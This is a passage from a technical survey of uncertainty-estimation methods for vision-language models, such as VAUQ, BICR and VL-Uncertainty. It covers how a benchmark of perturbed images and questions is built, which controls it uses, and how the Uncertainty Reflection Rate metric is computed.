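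Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-o*, applied the same approach to video, audio and point clouds, which are sets of points that describe a three-dimensional shape. They changed the speed of a video or the volume of a recording, for example, and reworded the question at the same time. For models that produce images or sound instead of text, they had another model describe each output in words and grouped the descriptions. Uncertainty-o separated right from wrong answers better than semantic entropy on all 12 question sets. Its largest lead was on descriptions of sound recordings, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.62. But its AUROC was below 0.57 on four of the sets, which is too low to be of much practical use.

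They also compared 24 ways of altering video, audio and point clouds. Edits that kept the meaning worked better on average than edits that changed it, such as cropping a video. This supports the reasoning behind the method, because if an edit removes the object being asked about, the answer can reasonably change, and a developer learns little about the original answer. According to Wang and colleagues, FESTA (functionally equivalent sampling for trust assessment, 2025) also alters the input and checks whether the answers remain consistent.

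### Sensitivity to wording

Altering the image and the question together makes it hard to know which change caused the answers to vary. Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, argue that the wording causes most of the variation. They combined several rewordings of each question with several altered versions of its image, collected an answer for every combination, and grouped the answers by meaning. For each group they calculated text purity, the share of answers that came from the group's most common wording, and image purity, the share that came from its most common image version.

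Suppose there are five wordings and five image versions, which makes 25 answers. If the answer depends only on the wording, and each wording leads to a different answer, there are five groups with a text purity of 100% and an image purity of 20%. If all 25 answers agree, both purities are 20%. Huy and colleagues found that text purity was higher on all four models they tested:

| Model | Text purity | Image purity |
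|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 54% | 39% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 54% | 43% |
| InternVL3.5 | 48% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 | 37% | 35% |

One objection is that the rewordings changed the input more than the image edits did. Huy and colleagues measured how far each edit moved an input in the internal space of a separate model, and found an average distance of 0.056 for rewordings and 0.012 for image edits. Stronger image edits might therefore have narrowed the gap. Sensitivity to wording may also help find errors, even if it reveals nothing about the image. In the VL-Uncertainty tests on MM-Vet, blurring alone classified 77.1% of answers correctly and rewording alone 74.3%, but the two together reached 82.1%, which is 11 more answers than blurring alone.

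Huy and colleagues propose visual semantic entropy, a score that alters only the image. It groups the model's answers by meaning, picks a representative answer for each group, and averages the distances between the representatives, giving more weight to larger groups. A split between "brown" and "orange" should therefore count for less than one between "brown" and "blue", whereas ordinary semantic entropy treats both splits the same.

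To show why the image needs altering, Huy and colleagues took wrong answers that Qwen2.5-VL gave to deliberately misleading images. They translated the model's internal representation of each image patch into probabilities over words and measured how spread out these were. Where the probabilities were concentrated on a few words, the model's sampled answers also agreed, so semantic entropy was low even though the answers were wrong. After they altered the images, the entropy rose. The experiment covered only wrong answers, and a rise is useful only if entropy rises less for right answers. In tests on five models and five question sets, they report that visual semantic entropy was more reliable than the scores they compared it with.

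No method of this type will detect an error that persists when the input is edited. If a strong blur has made the red kettle look clearly brown, the model will probably still answer "brown" when the blur is slightly stronger and the question is reworded.

### Answers that do not change when the evidence is gone

A model can also be confident because expectations from language override what the picture shows. Park and colleagues studied this with ViLP, which pairs each question with an ordinary picture and one that contradicts common expectations. Mean token entropy separated LLaVA-1.5-7B's wrong and right answers with an AUROC of 0.83 on the ordinary pictures, but only 0.48, slightly worse than chance, on the unexpected ones.

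Their score, VAUQ (vision-aware uncertainty quantification), measures how much the model's uncertainty rises when the important part of the image is hidden. The model first answers the question normally, and the software records the mean token entropy H. The software then uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each image patch contributes to each token of the answer, to find the patches that contributed most. It hides a fixed share of them and computes the entropy again for the same answer, which gives H_mask. The score is

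VAUQ = H − α · (H_mask − H),

where α sets how much weight the rise in entropy gets. Suppose α is 0.8 and the model gives two answers, each with an entropy of 0.5 bits. The first answer relies on the image, so hiding the key patches raises its entropy to 1.5. The second is a guess based on what such pictures usually show, and its entropy rises only to 0.55.

- Answer based on the image: 0.5 − 0.8 · (1.5 − 0.5) = −0.3
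- Guess: 0.5 − 0.8 · (0.55 − 0.5) = 0.46

Mean token entropy would rate the two answers as equally certain, but VAUQ rates the guess as much less certain. A negative value has no special meaning, since only the order of the scores matters.

Park and colleagues tested the two parts of the formula separately on ViLP. The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones.

| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B, ordinary | LLaVA-1.5-7B, unexpected | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unexpected |
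|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy H alone | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Rise in entropy alone | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| VAUQ | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

The rise in entropy does better than VAUQ on unexpected pictures but much worse on ordinary ones, so VAUQ is a compromise for developers who do not know which kind they will get. Over all of ViLP, VAUQ's AUROC on LLaVA-1.5-7B was 0.77, compared with 0.64 for semantic entropy and 0.56 for VL-Uncertainty. Park and colleagues compared VAUQ with eight other scores on four models and four question sets. It was best in 14 of the 16 combinations, although by only 0.001 in two of them.

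VAUQ is also fast, because it makes further passes over the existing answer instead of generating new ones. On LLaVA-1.5-7B it took 0.73 seconds per question, compared with 7.05 for semantic entropy and 13.6 for VL-Uncertainty. However, it requires access to the model's attention weights and token probabilities, so it can't be used with most closed models.

How well the score predicts hallucinations depends on which patches the software hides. Park and colleagues tested this on a question set that marks the region of each image needed for the answer. On LLaVA-1.5, hiding that region gave an AUROC of 0.786, hiding the patches chosen by attention gave 0.778, blanking the whole image gave 0.752, and hiding random patches gave 0.733. Attention was therefore almost as good as the human markings for locating the relevant evidence.

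The best values of α and of the share of hidden patches vary between question sets, and the main results appear to use values tuned on the test questions themselves. When Park and colleagues applied the values from MM-Vet to another set, CVBench, VAUQ's AUROC dropped only from 0.732 to 0.723, so tuning probably explains little of its lead there.

A correct answer can also depend very little on the image. If someone asks what colour the banana in a picture is, "yellow" is a good guess even when the banana is hidden, so VAUQ would flag a correct answer as suspect. Park and colleagues indeed found that smaller values of α worked better on questions that need the image less. Conversely, a model that misreads a blurred kettle as brown is still relying on the image, so hiding the kettle would raise the model's entropy and make the wrong answer look well supported.

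Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, use a missing image only to train their score, BICR (blind-image contrastive ranking). The VLM itself stays unchanged. For each training question, they record its internal state just before it starts to answer, once with the real image and once with a black image of the same size. They then train a small network, or probe, to predict from the internal state whether the answer will be correct. For every question that the model answered correctly, the training adds a penalty:

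Penalty = max(0, γ − (c_real − c_black))

Here c_real and c_black are the probe's confidence with the real and the black image, and γ is the smallest acceptable gap. If γ is 0.2 and the two confidences are 0.8 and 0.7, the penalty is 0.1, but it is zero if the confidence with the black image falls to 0.5. Two other terms in the training objective reward the probe for predicting correctness accurately. After training, the probe needs only the real image, so scoring a new question takes a single pass through the model.

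A weakness of this design is that the penalty applies to every correct answer, including those the model could have guessed without the image. For these answers, training raises the model's confidence when it is given the real image, even though the image contributed nothing.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained the probes on 20,000 questions from GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs. They tested five models on about 30,500 questions that also covered medical images, financial charts and college-level problems. BICR's AUROC averaged 0.786 and was the best on each of the five models. But 41% of the test questions came from GQA, so the average partly reflects performance on material similar to the training set. The seven methods compared with BICR did not include semantic entropy or VAUQ.

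### Results against matched controls

These methods differ from the simpler scores in several ways, such as the number of answers, the temperature and the software that judges meaning. Wang and colleagues therefore compared each one with a matched control, a simpler score that uses the same model, samples and settings. They used the VizWiz subsets from the previous section, where the task is to separate poor or ambiguous inputs from clean ones. Each cell in the table gives the method's AUROC, then its control's.

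| Method and control | Model | Image | Text | Cross-modal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Uncertainty / semantic entropy | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.61 / 0.65 | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.63 |
| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.59 |
| | Gemma 4 12B | 0.48 / 0.50 | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.64 / 0.70 |
| VAUQ / entropy with nothing hidden | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.76 / 0.74 |
| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.71 / 0.67 |
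| | Gemma 4 12B | 0.87 / 0.79 | 0.89 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.80 |
| BICR / same probe without the penalty | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.90 / 0.86 | 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.54 / 0.51 |
| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.46 / 0.45 | 0.55 / 0.56 |
| | Gemma 4 12B | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.80 / 0.80 |

VL-Uncertainty did worse than plain semantic entropy in all nine settings in the table, though the difference on Qwen's cross-modal items was only 0.003. Wang and colleagues also tested it on two closed models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it did worse in five of six settings. The exception was poor images on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where VL-Uncertainty scored 0.64 and semantic entropy 0.63. Most of the differences are smaller than the uncertainty in each AUROC, but nearly all of them favor semantic entropy.

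One possible reason is that a little extra blur hardly changes an image that is already blurred. When software applies two Gaussian blurs in turn, the combined radius is the square root of the sum of the squared radii. Adding a radius of 1.4 to a picture already blurred with a radius of 10 therefore gives √(10² + 1.4²), or about 10.1. The five versions of such a picture are nearly identical, so nearly all the variation comes from the rewording and the sampling. The blur in VizWiz photographs comes from a phone camera and is not exactly Gaussian, but the effect should be similar. The rewording model may also replace a vague question with a clearer one, and Wang and colleagues did not check whether each rewording kept the meaning.

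The settings used to compute the scores affected AUROC more than altering the input did. For poor images on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.85 in the main benchmark but only 0.65 as the control for VL-Uncertainty. The control used five samples instead of ten, a higher temperature, a different model to judge meaning, and counts of answers instead of token probabilities. Comparing VL-Uncertainty's 0.61 with 0.85 instead of 0.65 would greatly overstate the harm done by altering the input.

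In eight of the nine settings, VAUQ beat the entropy computed on the full image. The gains were only 0.01 to 0.04 on Qwen and LLaVA. They were larger on Gemma for poor images and poor questions, but using attention to choose which patches to hide was not the main reason. As a second control, Wang and colleagues hid the same number of randomly chosen patches. On Gemma, this gave an AUROC of 0.85 for poor images and 0.88 for poor questions, close to VAUQ's 0.87 and 0.89, so most of the gain came from hiding part of the image, whichever part it was. On Qwen, however, hiding random patches was worse than hiding nothing.

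BICR had the highest AUROCs of the three methods for poor images and poor questions on Qwen, but it was near chance on Qwen's cross-modal items and on everything with LLaVA. It reached 0.80 on Gemma's cross-modal items, so it does not always fail on ambiguous questions, but the probe without the penalty also reached 0.80 there. The penalty helped only on poor images and poor questions with Qwen and Gemma, where it added 0.02 to 0.04.

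### Poor inputs and wrong answers

The VizWiz comparison arguably tests something that VL-Uncertainty, VAUQ and BICR were not built for. Their scores are meant to separate wrong answers from right ones, whereas the benchmark tests whether they separate poor inputs from clean ones, without checking the answers. If a model answers correctly from a blurred photograph, a good uncertainty score should be low, but the benchmark would penalize that low score.

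Results for a simpler score suggest that this difference matters a lot. Response SVAR measures how strongly the model attends to the image while generating its answer, and treats low attention as a sign of uncertainty. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Wang and colleagues found that Response SVAR separated poor images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, slightly above VAUQ's 0.80. When Park and colleagues used SVAR to separate wrong answers from right ones on the same model, its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.62 on four question sets. The questions also differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but a score that ranks high on one test does not necessarily rank high on the other.

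The developers can also object that Wang and colleagues did not reproduce the original conditions. This affected BICR most. Wang and colleagues trained its probe on 430 questions, all about computer-generated CLEVR scenes, instead of 20,000 about real photographs, and then used it to score photographs taken by blind people. Its failure on LLaVA may therefore be due to the training data. For VAUQ, they used the values its developers had published for ViLP without tuning them for VizWiz. For VL-Uncertainty, they kept the published blur and rewording settings but prepared the images differently.

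These objections limit what readers can conclude about hallucinations from the low AUROCs, but they do not explain why VL-Uncertainty performs worse than its own control. Semantic entropy was tested on the same task with the same samples and was no better suited to it. The evidence on wrong answers is also mixed, since VL-Uncertainty beat semantic entropy in only ten of the 16 comparisons by Park and colleagues. Those ten included all four comparisons on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where it led by 0.06 to 0.19, so the benefit may depend on the model.

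A developer who wants to try VL-Uncertainty on a closed model should therefore also compute semantic entropy from the same number of answers to the unchanged input, and keep VL-Uncertainty only if it does better on questions with known answers. For an open model, VAUQ is easier to justify because it takes little compute and usually beat its control. In the sweep of 3,150 inputs described earlier, VL-Uncertainty would need 15,750 sampled answers in addition to the greedy ones, while VAUQ would need no further answers. BICR is a reasonable choice only for a developer who has thousands of labelled questions similar to those the system will receive.

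## Building the set of altered images and questions

A perturbation sweep tests an uncertainty score, using stronger edits than those in the previous section, which help to compute a score. A researcher builds the sweep in five steps: choose questions whose answers are easy to check, choose the kinds of damage, set the strength of each kind, add control edits, and verify that the answer key still applies to the damaged inputs. If the damage has changed the correct answer, a model that answers correctly will be marked as hallucinating.

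### Questions with a known answer

Wang and colleagues started from 900 clean items in six sets of 150. One set is the clean VizWiz subset, one comes from VQAv2, a standard collection of questions about everyday photographs, and four are CLEVR questions. They measured response on all six sets but tracking only on CLEVR, because measuring tracking requires knowing whether each answer is right. The crowd answers to VizWiz questions are a poor answer key. In a separate group of 300 items that met the rule for clean VizWiz photographs, 21% of the crowd answers were "unanswerable".

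Each CLEVR scene comes with a file, called a scene graph, that lists every object's colour, size, material and shape and records which objects are left of, right of, in front of or behind which others. Wang and colleagues used these files to fill in question templates, and a program computed the exact answers from them.

| Question type | What it asks | Written | Left after the audit | Accuracy on clean images, lowest to highest of seven models |
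|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | The colour, size, material or shape of one object | 150 | 127 | 51% to 92% |
| Counting | How many objects fit a description | 150 | 150 | 30% to 99% |
| Existence | Whether an object of some description is there | 150 | 129 | 80% to 100% |
| Relation | How objects stand to one another, or what lies in a given direction | 150 | 56 | 21% to 55% |

Computed answers can still be wrong or incomplete. When Wang and colleagues audited the 600 questions against the official scene graphs, 462 passed. Of the 138 that failed, 94 were relation questions. A relation question can easily have more than one right answer, for example when three objects stand to the left of the cube.

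Only questions that a model answers correctly on the clean image can produce a correct-to-wrong transition, so low clean accuracy shrinks the test further. Gemma 4 12B answered 12 of the 56 relation questions correctly (21%), so a perturbation could cause a new error on only those 12. A developer should check clean accuracy before running the sweep and write more questions of any type the model mostly fails.

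Another approach is to keep only questions that react to damage. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* starts from 4,000 multiple-choice questions and damages their images in 19 ways at five strengths. For each question and type of damage, it measures how much a model's answer varies across the five strengths:

Variation = K/(K − 1) · (1 − Σ π_k²)

Here K is the number of answer options and π_k is the share of the five answers that chose option k. If a model facing four options answers A three times and B twice, the variation is 4/3 · (1 − 0.36 − 0.16) = 0.64. If it gives the same answer every time, the variation is zero. A question stayed in the pool only if three small models showed some variation on it, which left 1,750 questions. A further selection that also favoured diverse images and wording left 849.

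This filter removes questions that a model can answer without looking closely, such as what colour a banana is, so each item yields more transitions on average. But the error rates no longer apply to ordinary questions. The selected set contains more maps, charts and web pages than the original pool, and fewer driving scenes. A developer who wants to know how often blur will cause errors in a product needs an unfiltered sample.

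### The 15 perturbation families

VLM-UQBench has seven families of image perturbation, five of text perturbation and three that weaken the fit between image and question. The strengths of the perturbations differ somewhat between datasets.

| Family | What it does, and the unit of strength | VizWiz | VQAv2 and CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Applies a Gaussian blur; radius in pixels | 5, 10, 15 | 5, 10, 15 |
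| Noise | Adds random values to the pixels; standard deviation | 100, 200, 250 | 50, 100, 150 |
| Brightness | Multiplies pixel values by a factor | 0.2, 4 | 0.2, 4 |
| Pixelation | Merges pixels into square blocks; block size in pixels | 10, 15 | 5, 10 |
| Cutout | Paints a square black; share of the image | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.4 |
| Salt-and-pepper | Turns random pixels black or white; share of pixels | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.3 |
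| Solarization | Inverts pixel values above a threshold | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Typos | Replaces letters with neighbours on the keyboard; share of letters | 0.05, 0.16 | 0.05, 0.15 |
| Dropped words | Deletes random words; share of words | 0.17, 0.25 | 0.15–0.18, 0.24–0.26 |
| Shuffled phrases | Swaps phrases within the question | Minor, strong | Minor, strong |
| Invalid rewrite | Makes the question senseless or impossible to answer by looking | One version | One version |
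| Subjective rewrite | Turns the question into a matter of opinion | One version | One version |
| Ambiguous rewrite | Broadens the question so that it fits several things in the image | One version | VQAv2 only |
| Evidence removed by question | Asks about something hidden or outside the frame | One version | VQAv2 only |
| Evidence removed by image | Darkens the part of the image that the question is about | One version | One version |

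A photograph can therefore have up to 27 altered versions: 16 with a damaged image, 8 with an altered question and 3 with a weakened fit.

Some image settings are more drastic than they look. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so multiplying them by 4 raises every value above 63 to the maximum, and a pale pink wall turns white. Noise with a standard deviation of 250 turns a mid-grey value pure black or pure white about 60% of the time. Solarization at a threshold of 1 inverts almost every pixel, which produces a photographic negative. A threshold of 2 gives nearly the same picture, so this family effectively has only one strength.

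Measuring the edits after making them is also worthwhile. The first version of VLM-UQBench defined the minor level of word dropping as a 5% chance of deleting each word, but the revised version reports that 15% to 18% of the words were deleted. Questions are short, and deleting one word from a six-word question removes 17% of it. Wang and colleagues have no record of how many swaps each question received when they shuffled phrases.

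GPT-4o, a language model, wrote the invalid and subjective rewrites. Its instructions for subjective rewrites gave the example of turning "What color is the flower?" into "Don't you think the color of flower looks beautiful?" It also had to inspect the image when writing ambiguous questions and questions about missing evidence. It could return an ambiguous question only if at least two visible things fitted it. A question about missing evidence had to ask about something closely related to the original question but not shown in the picture, such as a person standing just outside the frame.

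The image mask uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to estimate how relevant each patch is to the question. This gives a map M with values between 0 and 1, and the software dims each pixel accordingly:

New pixel = (1 − λM) · old pixel

When λ = 1, a patch with relevance 0.9 keeps a tenth of its brightness, and one with relevance 0.5 keeps half. The mask can therefore leave part of the evidence visible, and it will miss the evidence entirely if CLIP assigns high relevance to the wrong patches.

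### What happens to the correct answer

When a model answers the clean input correctly and the altered one incorrectly, the change is meaningful only if the perturbation left the correct answer unchanged, so that the original answer key still applies.

| Correct answer | Typical perturbations | What a good model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Moderate blur, noise, pixelation or change of brightness; salt-and-pepper; typos; a cutout that misses the object | Give the same answer as before |
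| Unrecoverable | Evidence removed by question or image; a cutout over the object; very strong image damage | Say that it cannot tell |
| Changed, or no longer unique | Invalid, subjective and ambiguous rewrites; solarization, for colours; some dropped words and shuffles | Give a different answer, or ask what the user means |

If the altered image still supports the original answer, a change from a right answer to a wrong one is the model's error and can be reliably labeled a hallucination. If the alteration removes the evidence, the label has two problems. A model that guesses "red" for a blacked-out kettle is marked right if the kettle was red, although nothing in the image supports the answer. If it guesses "blue", the label is correct, but whether a guess turns out right is partly luck, which no uncertainty score can be expected to predict.

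An alteration that changes the correct answer causes the opposite mistake. If the question about the flower becomes whether its colour is beautiful, "Yes, it's lovely" is a sensible reply, but the answer key is still "red", so the scorer marks the reply wrong. A good uncertainty score might stay low on this reply, and the test would then wrongly count that as a missed hallucination.

Solarization can change the correct answer to some questions but not others. A red object with the colour values (200, 30, 30) becomes (55, 225, 225), which is cyan. If a question asks for the object's colour, "cyan" correctly describes the altered image but doesn't match the answer key. The answer to a question about the object's shape stays the same. Wang and colleagues warn that the original answer may not describe the solarized image when the question asks for a colour. Existence and counting questions can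 have the same problem if they identify objects by colour. If someone asks whether there is a red cube and the only one now looks cyan, "no" is a fair answer. The simplest remedy is to use solarization only with questions that do not mention or ask for a colour.

Dropping words is harder to deal with because the effect varies between questions at the same strength. "What shape is the yellow metal object?" still makes sense without "is", but without "yellow" it may fit several objects. Shuffling words causes a similar problem in questions about relations, since swapping the two objects in "Is the cube left of the sphere?" reverses the answer.

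In the first version of VLM-UQBench, the hallucination rates included errors after dropped words and after invalid and subjective rewrites. The revised version still lists these transitions but no longer calls them hallucinations. Its main tracking results on the general scores use the seven image families and two text families, typos and shuffled phrases. Each is applied at one strength, with brightness both raised and lowered, which gives ten perturbations and 4,620 altered inputs for the 462 audited questions. Wang and colleagues did not verify that typos and shuffles preserve the meaning, so this smaller set still has some doubtful labels. All 15 families can still be used to measure how the scores respond, because that needs no answer key.

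### Updating the key or asking people

When a perturbation changes the correct answer, a researcher who wants to keep it can try to work out the new answer. *PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025) did this to study how sensitive 22 VLMs are to prompt changes. It mostly used questions that compare two pictures, such as "Which animal has longer fur?", with "left" and "right" as the options. Six of its 11 variations are reformulations that keep the correct answer, and five are semantic changes that alter it.

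| | Keeps the answer | Changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Rephrase as an instruction; shorten; lengthen | Add "not"; use an antonym; swap "more" and "less" |
| Image | Blur; brighten; rotate by 90° | Swap the two pictures; replace the winning picture with one that loses |

With a fixed list of options, a program can update the key automatically. If a question has one right option, adding "not" usually makes the other options right. This also changes how often a guess succeeds, so Schmalfuss and colleagues rescale accuracy by the score expected from guessing. For accuracy above that level, the formula is

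Rescaled accuracy = (accuracy − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate).

Suppose a model answers 70% of three-option questions correctly both before and after "not" is added. Adding "not" raises the guessing rate from 1/3 to 2/3, so the rescaled accuracy falls from 0.55 to 0.10. Without rescaling, the model would seem unaffected by the negation.

Changing the answer through the image takes much more work. According to the supplement to *PARC*, annotators had to find a suitable replacement picture by hand for every question, and between 5% and 28% of the questions in each of six datasets were kept. The supplement also explains that *PARC* has no ungrammatical edits because the researchers thought real users were unlikely to produce them. That is a reasonable argument against randomly deleting words, but people do make typos, so VLM-UQBench has good reason to include them.

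Even the reformulations preserve the answer only for some questions. Rotating two animals does not affect which has longer fur, but rotating a CLEVR scene would change which object is on the left. Another question in the PARC data, "Which cloud is whiter?", becomes unanswerable if the image is brightened enough to turn both clouds pure white. Across the 22 models, agreement with the original answers was 0.63 after brightening and 0.79 after blurring, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Some of that gap could come from comparisons that brightening made impossible.

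People can also label the altered items. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) uses UNK-VQA, a dataset of 99,996 items based on VQAv2. Its creators replaced words, negated questions, swapped or masked images, and copied parts of an image elsewhere in it. Annotators judged whether each altered question still had an answer, and if not, why. Of the 5,000 unanswerable items in one subset, 35% were hard to understand, 23% needed higher-level knowledge, 23% lacked information in the image, and 19% had several plausible answers. Every type of edit produced both answerable and unanswerable items, so the type of edit alone doesn't reliably show whether an item is answerable.

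The same work keeps all items derived from one original question on the same side of the train-test split. Training a probe such as BICR on perturbed inputs requires the same precaution, because otherwise the training data could include a blurred copy of a test item.

### Setting the strength

A perturbation that is too weak, such as a barely visible blur, produces neither a rise in uncertainty to detect nor a new error to predict. One that is too strong can lower the uncertainty score, because the model may output a refusal such as "I can't see anything." Refusing is a sensible response, but if all ten samples are refusals, semantic entropy falls to zero on the most degraded images in the test.

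Wang and colleagues chose the strengths by eye. They built a tool that shows a batch of images, for example 150, next to their altered versions, with a slider for the strength. Experts looked for settings where the damage was obvious but a person could still identify the object. A blur setting of 19, one of their examples of excessive damage, made the content unrecognisable. The rewrites have no slider, so they adjusted the instructions to the language model.

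This method is quick and catches useless settings, but Wang and colleagues did not measure how many of the altered items a person could still answer, and they acknowledge that the strengths are heuristic. A setting that looks acceptable across a batch can still be too strong for particular questions. For example, a blur that leaves a large cube recognisable may merge two small spheres and make counting impossible. Strengths also can't be compared directly between families of alterations, because their units differ. If a blur with a radius of 10 causes more errors than noise with a standard deviation of 50, the model is not necessarily more sensitive to blur in general.

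The strength can instead vary from image to image. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) starts with images in which the model reliably recognises an entity. It applies increasing amounts of blur, noise and compression together, and keeps the first version in which the model fails to recognise the entity. It discards images in which the model still recognises the entity at the highest level.

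That guarantees damage strong enough to matter for every image, which suits the paper's aim of separating failures to recognise the image from failures of knowledge. It is less suited to testing whether uncertainty scores track hallucinations, because every selected image is one the model failed on. Researchers would have no damaged images with right answers for comparison unless they also kept the last version of each image that the model recognised. Each model would also get different images, which makes models harder to compare. Most developers would do better to use several fixed strengths of damage and report the results for each separately.

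### Controls

A score that rises after damage might simply rise after any change. To test this, Wang and colleagues applied five answer-preserving edits to the same 900 clean items:

- saving the image as a JPEG at quality 70
- cropping 2.5% from each side
- making the image 10% brighter or darker
- changing the punctuation or capital letters of the question
- paraphrasing the question, if an entailment model judges the two versions equivalent

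On four models, the scores rose about as often after these edits as after resampling the answers to an unchanged input. However, the edits are both less harmful and much smaller than the harmful perturbations, so the control cannot fully separate the two explanations. A harder test would make a large change that does not affect the correct answer, such as blacking out a fifth of the image far from the object the question is about.

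Some edits may also change the correct answer. The crop removes almost 10% of the picture's area, which could cut off an object that needs to be counted, and Wang and colleagues did not check each item. An edit that preserves the correct answer can still change the model's answer. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025), minor visual changes altered a model's answer at least once for roughly a third of the images, and for half of the images with the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A developer should therefore grade the answers on the control items too, because an uncertainty score that rises when a harmless crop causes an error is working correctly.

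The second control tests whether scores respond to known ambiguity. Wang and colleagues took audited attribute and relation questions and broadened each one until at least two objects with different correct answers fitted the description. In a scene with a metal cube and a metal sphere, "What shape is the yellow metal object?" becomes "What shape is the metal object?" According to the scene graph, both "cube" and "sphere" are correct.

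Shortening a question might raise the score even without making it ambiguous. Each ambiguous question therefore has a partner that still has exactly one answer. In 85 of the 131 pairs, the partner loses the same number of descriptive words as the ambiguous question. For example, if the scene contains only one yellow object, the partner could be "What shape is the yellow object?" In the other 46 pairs, the partner is a paraphrase. The measure is the URR of the ambiguous questions minus the URR of their partners, and it was clearly positive on the three models with usable results.

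This design is stricter than the ambiguous rewrites in the main set, which must fit at least two visible things but need not have different answers for each. If a photograph shows two red mugs, "What colour is the mug?" could refer to either one, but the answer is red in both cases, so the ambiguity should not make a model's answers vary. The controlled version is the best case for agreement scores, because any two sampled answers that refer to different objects must disagree. It can also raise a score without real uncertainty, such as when a model lists both objects in some of its answers.

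### Checking the labels with people

Scene graphs verify the answer to a clean question, but they can't show whether a person could still find that answer in a damaged image. Human annotators can check this, as they did for *INFACT* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about videos. For each type of edit that should preserve the answer, three annotators who did not know the correct answers reviewed 200 randomly chosen altered items. They first judged whether each question was still answerable and, if so, chose an answer. Majority votes determined the share of items that remained answerable and the share of those whose answer matched the original key.

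The same check would take 5,400 judgements for the nine families that VLM-UQBench uses to measure tracking, with one strength per family and brightness counted once. With 200 items, a true rate of 95% would be measured to within about three percentage points, which is precise enough to identify a bad setting.

Even a small share of invalid items can matter because new errors are also fairly rare. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly with clean images but gets 20 of them wrong when the images are blurred, and people cannot answer 10 of the 100 from the blurred images. Up to half of the apparent hallucinations could then come from unanswerable questions. If annotators label every test item, the developer can remove those 10 and recompute the results. If they label only a sample, the developer can weaken the blur and check again.

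## Measuring whether a score rises when the input is altered

After running a model on the clean and altered inputs, a researcher can first check how often the uncertainty score went up. The Uncertainty Reflection Rate (URR) is the share of items whose score is higher after the perturbation than before:

URR = (number of items with U_altered > U_clean) / n

Here U is the uncertainty score and n is the number of items.

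### A worked example

Suppose a researcher blurs ten photographs and the scores change by 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, −0.3, 0.2, 0.0, 0.4, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.0. Six scores rise, two fall and two stay the same. Wang and colleagues mostly use a strict URR, which counts a tie as no rise and gives 6/10 = 0.6 here. A tie-corrected URR counts each tie as half a rise, which gives (6 + 2 · ½)/10 = 0.7.

Both versions ignore the size of the change. If each of the six rises had been only 0.01, the strict URR would still be 0.6, although the average change would be −0.034 instead of 0.18. A score can have a high URR but little practical use. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the average token probability of Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed at about 0.999 on VQAv2 questions. Wang and colleagues tested the same model with different questions and settings, and found that perplexity, which ranks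 answers in the same order, rose on 76% of items in a typical image test. A move from 0.999 to 0.998 counts as a full response in URR, but few developers could set a threshold between those values.

### Why 0.5 is the wrong comparison

It may seem natural to compare URR with 0.5, as if an ineffective perturbation would raise half of the scores and lower the other half. This ignores ties. If a perturbation has no effect, rises and falls are equally likely, so the expected strict URR is

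(1 − t)/2,

where t is the share of ties. In the example with ten photographs, t is 0.2, so the right comparison is 0.4. Ties are common with agreement scores, because a model that gives ten identical answers both times gets the lowest possible score both times.

With fewer samples, ties can make a score look as if it usually falls when the input is damaged. VL-Uncertainty uses five answers, which can form only seven combinations of group sizes, so many of its comparisons were probably ties. Its median URR of 0.39 across the image perturbations on Qwen2.5-VL-7B therefore doesn't necessarily mean that damage usually made the model more certain. Semantic entropy computed from five answers to the unchanged input also had a median of 0.39.

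Agreement scores also change when the input does not, because each set of sampled answers is different. When Wang and colleagues drew a second set of ten answers to the same VizWiz inputs, the rank correlation between the first and second scores was as low as 0.72 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.52 on Gemini 3.8 Flash. They therefore compare URR with the sampling-noise level, which is the URR between two sets of answers to an unchanged input. A researcher can measure it in two ways:

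- **Split halves.** Compute the score once from answers 1–5 and once from answers 6–10, and count how often the second is higher. This requires no new answers, but each score rests on half as many answers as in the real test.
- **A fresh draw.** Sample ten more answers to the clean input and compare their score with the original one. This doubles the sampling on clean inputs but matches the number of answers in the real test.

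With split halves, the strict noise level ranged from 0.45 to 0.48 on the four models that Wang and colleagues tested most fully. Counting ties as half raised it to between 0.49 and 0.51, as the formula predicts. On individual sets of 150 images, the strict level ranged from 0.35 to 0.52, so a URR of 0.50 would be well above the noise on one set and slightly below it on another.

Neither method suits scores that use only the greedy answer. Rerunning the model on the same input should produce the same answer and score, so every comparison is a tie and the noise level is zero. Almost any edit would then appear to produce a response. The URR after answer-preserving edits is a better reference for these scores.

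### How precise URR is

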